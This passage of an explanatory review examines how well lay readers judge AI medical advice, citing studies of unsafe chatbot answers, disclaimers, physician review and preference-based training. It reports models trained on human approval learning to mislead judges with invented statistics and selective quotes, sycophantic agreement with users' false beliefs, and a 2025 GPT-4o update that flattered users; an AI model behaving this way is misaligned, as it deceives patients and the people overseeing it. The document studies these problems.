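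The first failure, describing symptoms incompletely, has little to do with detecting errors. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of these the participant later mentioned more. Even a small omission could change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started.

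The second failure bears more directly on whether lay readers can pick out the good parts of an AI's advice. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. They did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the LLMs' suggestions, which would have averaged about 34%.

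Even this small advantage may not come from judging the suggestions, since participants could also name conditions they had thought of themselves. On the other hand, not every condition missing from the doctors' list was a bad suggestion, since a chatbot might reasonably mention a minor illness that four doctors didn't think worth listing. Participants may also have left out conditions they believed were possible, for example because they had decided to see a doctor and didn't much care which diagnosis justified it. But the control group answered the same questions and named relevant conditions more often, so the way the researchers asked can't explain why LLM users did worse.

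People judging moles accepted too many wrong diagnoses, while people talking to chatbots failed to use good suggestions. These results seem to conflict, but a poor ability to tell right advice from wrong would explain both. People who can't tell the difference will tend to accept a single confident diagnosis, and will choose more or less arbitrarily when a chatbot offers two or three.

Some participants caught mistakes. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant steered it to the right conclusion. Another participant appears to have held back some symptoms to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted them. This check needs no medical training, but it only works if the person knows which symptoms to hold back. Others relied on worse cues, and one explained their choice by saying the AI "seemed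 pretty confident".

Participants who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do, but they were more likely to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes (p < 0.0001), so their opinions would not have revealed the problem.

### How far the results carry over

As in many of the rating experiments, the chatbot users only imagined being ill. Unlike sick people, they had all the important symptoms in writing, though the researchers included irrelevant details so that users had to choose what to report. A sick person can also answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to keep asking. In the mole experiment, participants couldn't know the patient's age or whether the mole had changed. They also had to choose between two diagnoses, whereas the useful decision at home is whether to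 have the mole examined.

Both studies also used models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4V wrote its explanations in 2024, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October of that year. A chatbot could reduce the first loss in the conversations by asking about missing symptoms, and the second by ranking its suggestions clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

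Testing a newer model on its own would not show whether people would do better with its help. Bean and colleagues tested their three LLMs on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. They also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios.

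## Patient safety: surveys, error rates, case reports and physician review

A wrong answer harms a patient only if several things happen in turn. The chatbot has to give unsafe advice, the reader has to accept it, and the reader has to act on it before anyone corrects them. (Doing nothing also counts as acting, as when someone having a heart attack stays at home.) The action then has to leave the patient worse off than they would otherwise have been. As a formula, the chance that an answer does harm is

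P(harm) = P(unsafe) × P(accepted, if unsafe) × P(acted on, if accepted) × P(harm, if acted on)

Physicians have graded chatbots' answers for safety, which gives estimates of the first term. The rating experiments give estimates of the second, but they used different answers. There is much less evidence on the third, and most of it is what people said they would do about an imagined illness. For the fourth, the evidence here comes from individual case reports. The formula covers only harm from bad advice, so it leaves out good advice that readers ignore and cases in which a chatbot's answer helps someone.

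### How many people ask

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, does so in a given week. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number who ask health-related questions at more than 300 million a week. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, since "health-related" could cover exercise and recipes as well as healthcare.

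Many of these questions are not requests for medical advice. The January count includes people comparing insurance plans or disputing a bill, and presumably doctors and nurses who use ChatGPT at work.

Estimates of how many American adults use AI for health vary between surveys. In OpenAI's survey, three in five had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about one in three as of March 2026. The survey questions probably differed, since OpenAI's figure includes billing and insurance claims, while the lower figure covers only health information or advice.

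DeVerna and colleagues also cite a nationally representative survey from early 2026, in which 65% of people who used AI for health advice said that wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36% said that they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Both reasons suggest that people often turn to a chatbot when they have no clinician to ask, or don't want to ask one. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If clinics are open from Monday to Friday, those hours make up only 27% of the week, so people seem to ask at all hours rather than mainly when clinics are shut. But because most of these conversations happen outside clinic hours, a person who doubts an answer usually can't ring the doctor's office about it straight away.

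These figures all measure use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then sees a doctor counts the same as someone who stops taking a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice. The first person's doctor can correct a wrong answer, so an estimate of harm would need to separate the two cases.

### How often chatbots give unsafe answers

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots, and fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The questions were common web searches that asked for advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and covered general medicine, women's health and children's health. The physicians called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if any part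 of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic | 21.6% | 27.5% | 31.5% | 43.2% |
| Unsafe | 5.0% | between 5.0% and 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.1% |

Two other studies found higher rates. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues held a week-long competition at an American university in which 34 students and staff asked chatbots real or imagined health questions. Physicians scored the 212 answers from 0 to 5 on several scales. For validity, 76.2% of the answers scored at least 3. For harm, 67.3% scored 2 or less, so about a third counted as harmful.

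In the third study, published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers. They classed 30% as somewhat problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, a total of 49.6% (HealthDay, *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics*, 2026).

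| | Web-search questions | Competition | *BMJ Open* audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 888 | 212 | 250 |
| When the chatbots answered | Almost all September to December 2024 | Autumn 2024 | February 2025 |
| Chatbots | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama | Gemini (140 answers), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI |
| Graders | One physician per answer | One physician per answer | Two experts |
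| Broader measure of failure | 21.6–43.2% problematic | 23.8% not valid | 49.6% problematic |
| More serious failure | 5.0–13.5% unsafe | 32.7% harmful | 19.6% highly problematic |

Much of the difference comes from the questions. Tiller and colleagues wrote theirs to resemble misinformation that circulates online and to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended questions, which people at home probably ask often, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half of the questions were open-ended, which fits the published counts, about 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions.

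Competitors at the university also had a reason to look for bad answers, because the participant whose entries got the highest harm ratings won $1,000. Another $1,000 went to the best answer, so the entries may include more very good and very bad answers than ordinary use would produce.

The studies also set different thresholds for danger. In the competition, a harm score of 3 meant "average" and was enough to count an answer as harmful. In the *BMJ Open* audit, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, even a harmless one. (BMJ Group gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were *highly* problematic. ScienceAlert gives the same 58% for all of Grok's problematic answers, next to 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, which is more likely to be right.)

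Both of the first two studies included GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. The physicians rated 13.5% of its answers to web-search questions as unsafe, and five of its 26 competition answers, or 19%, as harmful. With only 26 answers, the true competition rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 38%. The two studies' rates for GPT-4o may therefore differ much less than their overall rates do, and the competition's overall rate is higher partly because many of its answers came from Gemini.

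Neither study graded physicians' answers to the same questions. Draelos and colleagues expect that physicians give unsafe advice far less than 5% of the time, because a physician can see the patient's records and often the patient. That is a reasonable guess, but they have no data on it. A single physician's verdict is also unreliable, as the disagreements over GPT-3's answers showed. The ranking of the chatbots is more trustworthy than the rates, because the same physician graded all four answers to a question, so a strict grader would have been strict with all four.

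### What the unsafe answers look like

The physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study found poor writing less often than any other fault. The most common fault was failing to ask the patient something important before giving advice. Because the chatbots almost never asked anything, the physicians recorded this fault only when the omission made the answer problematic.

One question was how to get mucus out of a child's throat. GPT-4o's suggestions were to keep the child well hydrated and perhaps give warm soup or herbal tea. This advice is fine for a five-year-old but can kill a newborn, whose body can't cope with that much water. A parent who didn't know of the danger could check every sentence and find nothing false, because the problem is a missing warning about the baby's age. The question didn't give the age, and GPT-4o's answer didn't request it.

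Another question was what to do if a child swallows a penny. GPT-4o's answer didn't mention that the object might be something else. A physician would first want to rule out a button battery, which doctors have to remove urgently. The reader supplied the mistaken assumption, so the answer agreed with what they already believed. If readers accept answers that fit their beliefs, this kind of error should be especially hard for them to catch.

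These errors are quite different from the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, which readers in Denecke and Gabarron's study mostly rejected. A reader can recognise that claim as false without further information.

An unsafe answer is a potential danger that won't hurt most of the people who read it. One example of faulty advice from Draelos and colleagues is to eat potassium-rich foods to lower blood pressure, which suits many people but could stop the heart of someone with kidney disease. They list the worst outcome each answer might lead to, which they note is not necessarily the most likely. In the competition, more answers counted as harmful (32.7%) than as invalid (23.8%), so at least about 9% must have been both valid and harmful, and judging by accuracy alone would have classed them as safe.

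### Newer models

All three studies tested chatbots that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, has become better at recognising emergencies, asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. It also reports that every version of GPT-5.6 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks. If the improvement in asking for context is real, it addresses the most common fault in the 2024 answers.

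A better score on a company's own test doesn't show how many answers in 1,000 are unsafe. Draelos and colleagues point out that the original HealthBench deducts points only for unsafe statements that clinicians listed in advance for each question, and no list can cover every way to give bad medical advice. The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study found that newer chatbots rarely invented facts and that potential harm was low on average, but a low average can include a few dangerous answers, so it doesn't give an unsafe rate either. The 5% to 13% range is best read as an estimate for late 2024. Rates for the same questions are probably lower today, but how much lower is unknown.

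The error rate also depends on what the patient types in. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes a January 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that gave 20 models false medical claims. The models accepted the claims about one time in three. They did so about 9% of the time when the claim was in casual language, like a Reddit post, and 46% of the time when it was in the language of a hospital discharge note.

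This matters more as people give chatbots their medical records. OpenAI now lets American users connect their records to ChatGPT, which could supply the facts missing from the answers above, such as a baby's age or a kidney condition. But OpenAI warns that the records may be out of date and list a medication the patient no longer takes. A model that relies too heavily on clinical language would base its advice on that entry, and the advice would look well informed.

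### How many unsafe answers readers would accept

If chatbots gave lay readers 1,000 answers, about 50 to 130 would be unsafe, based on the rates Draelos and colleagues found. Readers accepted 23% of the inaccurate answers in Denecke and Gabarron's study and 87% in the main experiment by Shekar and colleagues. The table shows the number of unsafe answers multiplied by each acceptance rate.

| | 50 unsafe answers | 130 unsafe answers |
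|---|---|---|
| Readers accept 23% | 12 accepted | 30 accepted |
| Readers accept 87% | 44 accepted | 113 accepted |

The result ranges from about 12 to 113 accepted unsafe answers per 1,000. Uncertainty about readers contributes more to this range than uncertainty about chatbots, because the acceptance rate varies by a factor of almost four and the unsafe rate by a factor of less than three.

If 130 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and readers behave like those who saw GPT-3's answers, 12% of the answers they accept will be unsafe, barely less than the 13% they started with. If they behave like Denecke and Gabarron's participants, the share falls to 4.4%. But those participants also did not accept a quarter of the accurate answers, so readers like them would fail to accept about 218 of the 870 safe answers.

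This calculation combines unrelated samples. The unsafe answers came from four chatbots in 2024, while the acceptance rates come from readers who judged GPT-3's mistakes and wrong answers that researchers had asked an AI tool to write. None of those readers saw the unsafe answers. They might have rejected the most alarming ones, such as the suggestion to shake a child's head to get playdough out of an ear. But if they had accepted nearly all of the answers whose only fault was a missing warning, which is just as possible, even 87% could be too low.

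The study also measured acceptance of advice, not harm. Participants said they were fairly willing to follow GPT-3's inaccurate advice, but their ratings can't be converted into the share of people who would follow it. Some would look the matter up first, and some unsafe advice is dangerous only for certain patients. The number of people harmed per 1,000 answers must therefore be lower than the number of unsafe answers accepted, possibly by a factor of ten or a thousand.

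Draelos and colleagues estimate that 43 million Americans, about one adult in six, ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month, and conclude that even at a 5% rate the chatbots give over two million unsafe responses. This counts one question per person and treats every question as a request for advice, the type they chose to study because it carries the most risk. The same calculation with OpenAI's 40 million daily users would give two million unsafe answers every day. That figure would be even less reliable, because it applies a rate for selected medical questions to a count that includes people using the chatbot for insurance paperwork.

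### What case reports can establish

A 60-year-old man read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His case appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025. According to DeVerna and colleagues, his doctors heard about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once he was lucid enough to explain the substitution. They could not retrieve the conversation and said they would never know for certain what he had read.

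The case is clear evidence for the later steps in the chain, because the man acted on what he believed and was badly hurt. The first step, what ChatGPT told him, is uncertain. It may have recommended eating bromide, which would be an unsafe answer. It may instead have mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other setting, such as cleaning, and the man may have dangerously misread a more or less true answer as advice about his diet. These two problems call for different remedies.

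In another published case, which Draelos and colleagues cite, ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man who was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. The reassurance delayed his care, so the harm depends on how soon he would have sought help without ChatGPT.

Two cases show that this kind of harm can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many other people a chatbot has harmed or how many received similar advice and came to no harm. Most such harm would go unnoticed. Draelos and colleagues note that hardly anyone checks a patient's chat history after a catastrophe, and DeVerna and colleagues add that a person whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. Case reports also overrepresent unusual harms, since doctors are more likely to write up a strange poisoning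 than a delayed appointment. Delays could easily be the more common harm, though they would lead to far fewer reports.

Stories of benefit have the same problem. Draelos and colleagues mention several from the news and social media, including a boy whose spinal condition ChatGPT helped to identify and a man with a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue whom it sent to an emergency department. OpenAI's January report features a woman whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose that story to illustrate its product, and a count of stories of harm and benefit would mostly reflect who had a reason to tell them.

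DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to access their own health conversations with chatbots, and want someone to collect and investigate harmful ones, as regulators do with bad reactions to drugs. Access would have let the man's doctors see what he had read. The reports would also reveal new kinds of harm, but reports alone wouldn't show how often harm occurs, since people report only what they notice. To estimate that, researchers could ask every patient who arrives at a sample of emergency departments whether they had consulted a chatbot first, read the conversation with their permission, and have doctors judge whether it sped up or delayed their arrival. This would still miss people who consulted a chatbot and stayed at home.

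### Disclaimers

One safeguard is for the chatbot to tell readers that it isn't a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often models do this. In early 2025, they put 500 medical questions based on common searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

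The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. A trend line through these four averages is not very reliable, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash. That model included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while most of the other 2024 models included hardly any.

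The decline within each company is better evidence. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% to 16.5% with GPT-4 and to zero with GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, xAI's from 6% to zero, and Anthropic's from 7.3% to 1.8%. BMJ Group likewise describes the answers in the *BMJ Open* audit as confident, with few caveats, and reports only two refusals in 250 attempts.

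Disclaimers were also rare where they might matter most. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues sent their questions through developer interfaces, so they didn't see any standing notice that a chatbot's website shows below the conversation. They also didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't describe the model's limits. An answer without a disclaimer by their definition could therefore still include that advice. Their definition makes sense for their purpose, but for a patient's safety, advice to see a doctor may be more useful than a statement such as "I am not a doctor". It tells the reader what to do, and a doctor can then catch an error that the reader missed.

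Readers may lose little when disclaimers disappear. In the experiments on style, general disclaimers and a "verify" cue that didn't lead to any checking had little or no effect on trust. A notice that appears on every answer also doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, with wording that varies with the seriousness of the case. Varying the wording seems more promising than adding a disclaimer to every answer. A strong warning that appears only on questions about, for example, infants or drug doses could make people check where a mistake would be worst, even if they still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. None of the experiments described here has tested such a warning on accurate and inaccurate answers.

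### Review by a physician

Another safeguard is to have a physician check the chatbot's answers, but how well this works depends on how often physicians catch the errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, primary care physicians' accuracy seemed to hold steady when the AI was wrong, but it was so low to begin with that we can learn little from the result. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* provides clearer evidence, because its 46 physicians worked in dermatology and answered 70.8% of the questions correctly without help.

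Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy to 82.6%.

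In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). When CORA was right, they ended up right 90% of the time. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, higher than the physicians did with its help. Lay people judging moles showed the same pattern, at a lower level of skill. Reviewers might catch more errors if they only had to flag doubtful answers, without knowing the right ones.

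Physicians were much less likely to keep a correct answer when they thought CORA's sources supported its wrong one. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

These results do not establish that citations caused the physicians to give way, because the citations were not randomly assigned and the physicians judged the sources themselves. A wrong answer that a real source appears to support is likely to be more plausible, and would persuade people even without the source. Physicians who were already starting to agree with CORA's answer may also have judged its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge them separately. The numbers are also small, and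 the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers could show the same wrong answer to some physicians with a citation and to others without one.

Physicians also accepted more right answers when CORA appeared to have support. When they had started out wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time with a supporting source and 34.0% without one. But physicians who saw support also gave up a right answer in 65% of the cases where they should have kept it. The two situations involve different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose. The pattern looks like a large shift in the physicians' threshold for accepting CORA's answers, much like the shift that LLM explanations produced in lay people. There is no sign that the physicians became better at telling when CORA was right.

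Lay readers are likely to benefit even less from citations. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked a link for only about a third of the questions, and someone who opens a dermatology guideline may not be able to tell whether it supports the answer. The cited sources also may not exist. In the *BMJ Open* audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list, and the references were on average only 40% complete.

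The CORA experiment probably understates what a patient's own doctor can do. Its questions came with all the relevant facts and a fixed set of answers, so the physicians had no reason to ask anything. Asking questions is a large part of a doctor's job, and the most common fault in the answers Draelos and colleagues collected was that the chatbot failed to ask a question it should have asked first. For example, a doctor who hears that a parent plans to give a baby water will ask how old the baby is.

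In ordinary use, doctors can't review chatbot answers before patients read them. It took fifteen physicians to grade 888 answers, and OpenAI reports billions of ChatGPT messages about healthcare each week. Doctors will mostly review answers afterwards, if a patient mentions a chatbot's answer or the doctor thinks to ask.

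## What follows for judging AI by what users prefer

When no doctor reviews an AI's answers, patients depend heavily on how developers train and test the model. One common method, preference-based evaluation, judges answers by how well people like them. If those people often can't tell right medical answers from wrong ones, wrong answers can get high ratings, and a model trained on those ratings can learn to write more of them.

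### From a preference to a training signal

Developers collect preferences in several ways. They ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same question, ask them to rate a single answer, or count the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users. To turn paired choices into scores, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

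P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. (The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning.)

With one term for accuracy and one for style, the score is

r = a × accuracy + s × style

Accuracy is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and style measures how polished, warm or well organised the answer is. The weights a and s measure how strongly people's choices respond to accuracy and style, respectively. Someone who cares only about accuracy but can't spot errors will choose as if a were zero, so a low value of a doesn't mean that people don't care about accuracy.

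Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to train an LLM. Developers first fit a reward model, a second AI system that learns from people's choices to predict the score of any answer, including answers nobody has read. The LLM then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty normally keeps the LLM's writing from changing too much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states that training ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. Clicks can also serve as a reward signal, alongside others such as correctness.

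### How a wrong answer can win

Suppose a reader compares an accurate and an inaccurate answer to the same question. The reader accepts or rejects each one independently, prefers an accepted answer to a rejected one, and otherwise picks at random. If A and E are again the acceptance rates for accurate and inaccurate answers, the accurate answer wins with probability

P = 1/2 + (A − E)/2

The accurate answer wins 54% of comparisons with the rates from the GPT-3 experiment (95% and 87%) and 76% with those from Denecke and Gabarron's study (75% and 23%). In the Bradley-Terry model, a is 0.16 in the first case and 1.15 in the second.

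Suppose the inaccurate answer is better written, so that it would win 60% of comparisons if the two answers were equally accurate. This is a style advantage of 0.41. The table shows how often the accurate answer would still win.

| Acceptance rates (accurate, inaccurate) | Equal style | Inaccurate answer has better style |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 87% | 54% | 44% |
| 75% and 23% | 76% | 68% |

The first result has reversed, and any style advantage above 0.16 would have reversed it. Length alone can give an advantage close to that. Arena.ai, a website where people vote on pairs of AI answers, published a weight for length of 0.249 in 2024, and *RSI Arena* (2026) found 0.394 in one stage of its voting. If both used the scale in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which divides the difference in length by the combined length, an answer three times as long as the other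 answer gains 0.12 with the first weight and 0.20 with the second. The votes were not specifically on medical answers, and a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

More voters would not solve the problem. If each has a 44% chance of choosing the accurate answer, the majority of 101 independent voters will choose it only about 11% of the time. Without the style advantage, the majority would be right 79% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, unlike a bias that everyone shares. Shapira and colleagues show that reward models can likewise learn a shared bias even from unlimited data.

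Training can then turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose an LLM at first gives the accurate answer and the better-written inaccurate one equally often. The inaccurate answer's reward is 0.25 higher, so the LLM would give the inaccurate answer 77% of the time after training with β = 5, and 92% of the time with β = 10.

Leaderboards can estimate the effect of style from the votes and remove it, as Arena.ai has done by default since May 2025. In the example, this would bring the accurate answer back to 54%. This correction wouldn't help voters notice errors, and it only accounts for measured features, such as length and the number of headings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French leaderboard, warns against treating the corrected score as a pure measure of skill.

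The 54% figure may be too low, because a reader who accepts both answers may still find one more convincing. If readers chose the answer that made the stronger impression, signal detection theory predicts that those with a d-prime of 0.52 would choose the accurate one 64% of the time. The same style advantage would then reduce that to 55%, still above chance. Preferences from readers this weak at detecting errors can still provide a useful signal, but other influences can easily obscure it.

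### Whether preferences underrate accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether quality scores reflect errors. One group of online workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most written by LLMs, and another group scored the same texts for overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, not medical answers. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

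Part of the reason may be that the workers marking errors were unreliable. They agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and inconsistent marking makes the estimated effect of an error smaller. This explanation would also be worrying, because it would mean that people often missed factual errors even when they were looking for them.

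Hosking and colleagues also instructed LLMs to write assertively or cautiously, then compared the workers' verdicts with their own careful annotations of a sample. The workers found too few factual errors overall and missed more in assertive texts. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though it is unclear which caused which. The researchers suggest that training on preferences makes models more assertive, but they base this on one model trained that way, Llama 2, which was more assertive than others with similar quality scores and may have differed from them in many other ways.

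People may also prefer less accurate medical advice for reasons that have little to do with polish. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), 100 people in urban India chose between two chatbots, Verity and Max. Verity was apparently the one that gave accurate advice even when people would find it hard to accept. Participants generally expected a request for medical advice to end in some treatment, so advice to go without treatment was hard to accept. Of the 50 participants with more education, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of the 50 with less. Overall, Max won 54 to 46, but a developer who asked only the more educated group would have chosen Verity. The result of a preference test can depend on who takes part, and adding more people of the same kind doesn't change that.

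### What training on approval does to errors

The most direct evidence about training comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small LLMs with RLHF and had people judge the models' outputs from before and after the training on two non-medical tasks. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the LLM arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

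The reward for reading came from people's judgments, either general votes from Arena.ai (then called Chatbot Arena) or ratings of answers to similar questions. The reward for programming depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, which stood in for human judgment.

| | Reading, general votes | Reading, specific ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
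| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points (given as percentages in the abstract), an increase of half or more over the starting rates.

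These figures also show that people became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just readier to approve everything. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, approvals of wrong outputs must have risen by 8 to 14 per 100 outputs. Approvals of right outputs rose by 1 per 100 in the first column, fell by 5 in the second and did not change in the third. In earlier experiments, by contrast, warm wording and hedges mostly changed how readily people accepted any answer.

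The trained models had learned to argue better for wrong answers. They contradicted themselves less, invented statistics and quoted selectively from the passage. The fault lay in the reward rather than in this kind of training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

It is unknown whether the same happens with medical answers. The models studied were much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, and developers now combine many reward signals. But the readers in the study had the passage in front of them and earned a bonus for being right, while a patient at home usually has nothing comparable to check an answer against.

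### Agreement and warmth

A model can also earn approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model endorses a false or unsound belief. Shapira and colleagues used general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They had an LLM write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell where correction did. Preference training can therefore also make a model more truthful.

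They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the reply, because people with a misconception will like having it confirmed. This is a conjecture, but users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own questions. For example, a parent who wrongly assumes that a child has swallowed a penny might prefer an answer that accepts that assumption.

Only one of the training experiments here included medical questions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations to make them warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five LLMs, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points. The increase averaged 7.4 points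 over four sets of questions, and was larger when users said they were sad (11.9 points) or stated a wrong belief (11 points). The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points must refer to particular models or conditions rather than to these averages.

Three of the models were also trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Their error rates then ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so training in itself did not cause the rise in errors.

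The Bradley-Terry example treats accuracy and style as separate, but when Ibrahim and colleagues made models' style warmer, their answers also became less accurate. If users prefer warmer answers and developers train for warmth, models could make more mistakes and readers could become more willing to accept them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only part of this. Their models learned by imitation rather than from preferences, and no lay readers judged the wrong medical answers.

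### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reported that user approval contributed to a bad release. It introduced an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

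The checks before release did not prevent this. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the trial was a poor way to detect that the model had become too eager to please.

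This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and several changes happened at once, so it doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI also reports no comparison of medical answers before and after the update. The case is good evidence that a widely used chatbot can please users in a trial and still be worse, but it doesn't show that the update gave people wrong medical advice more often.

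### Criteria written by physicians

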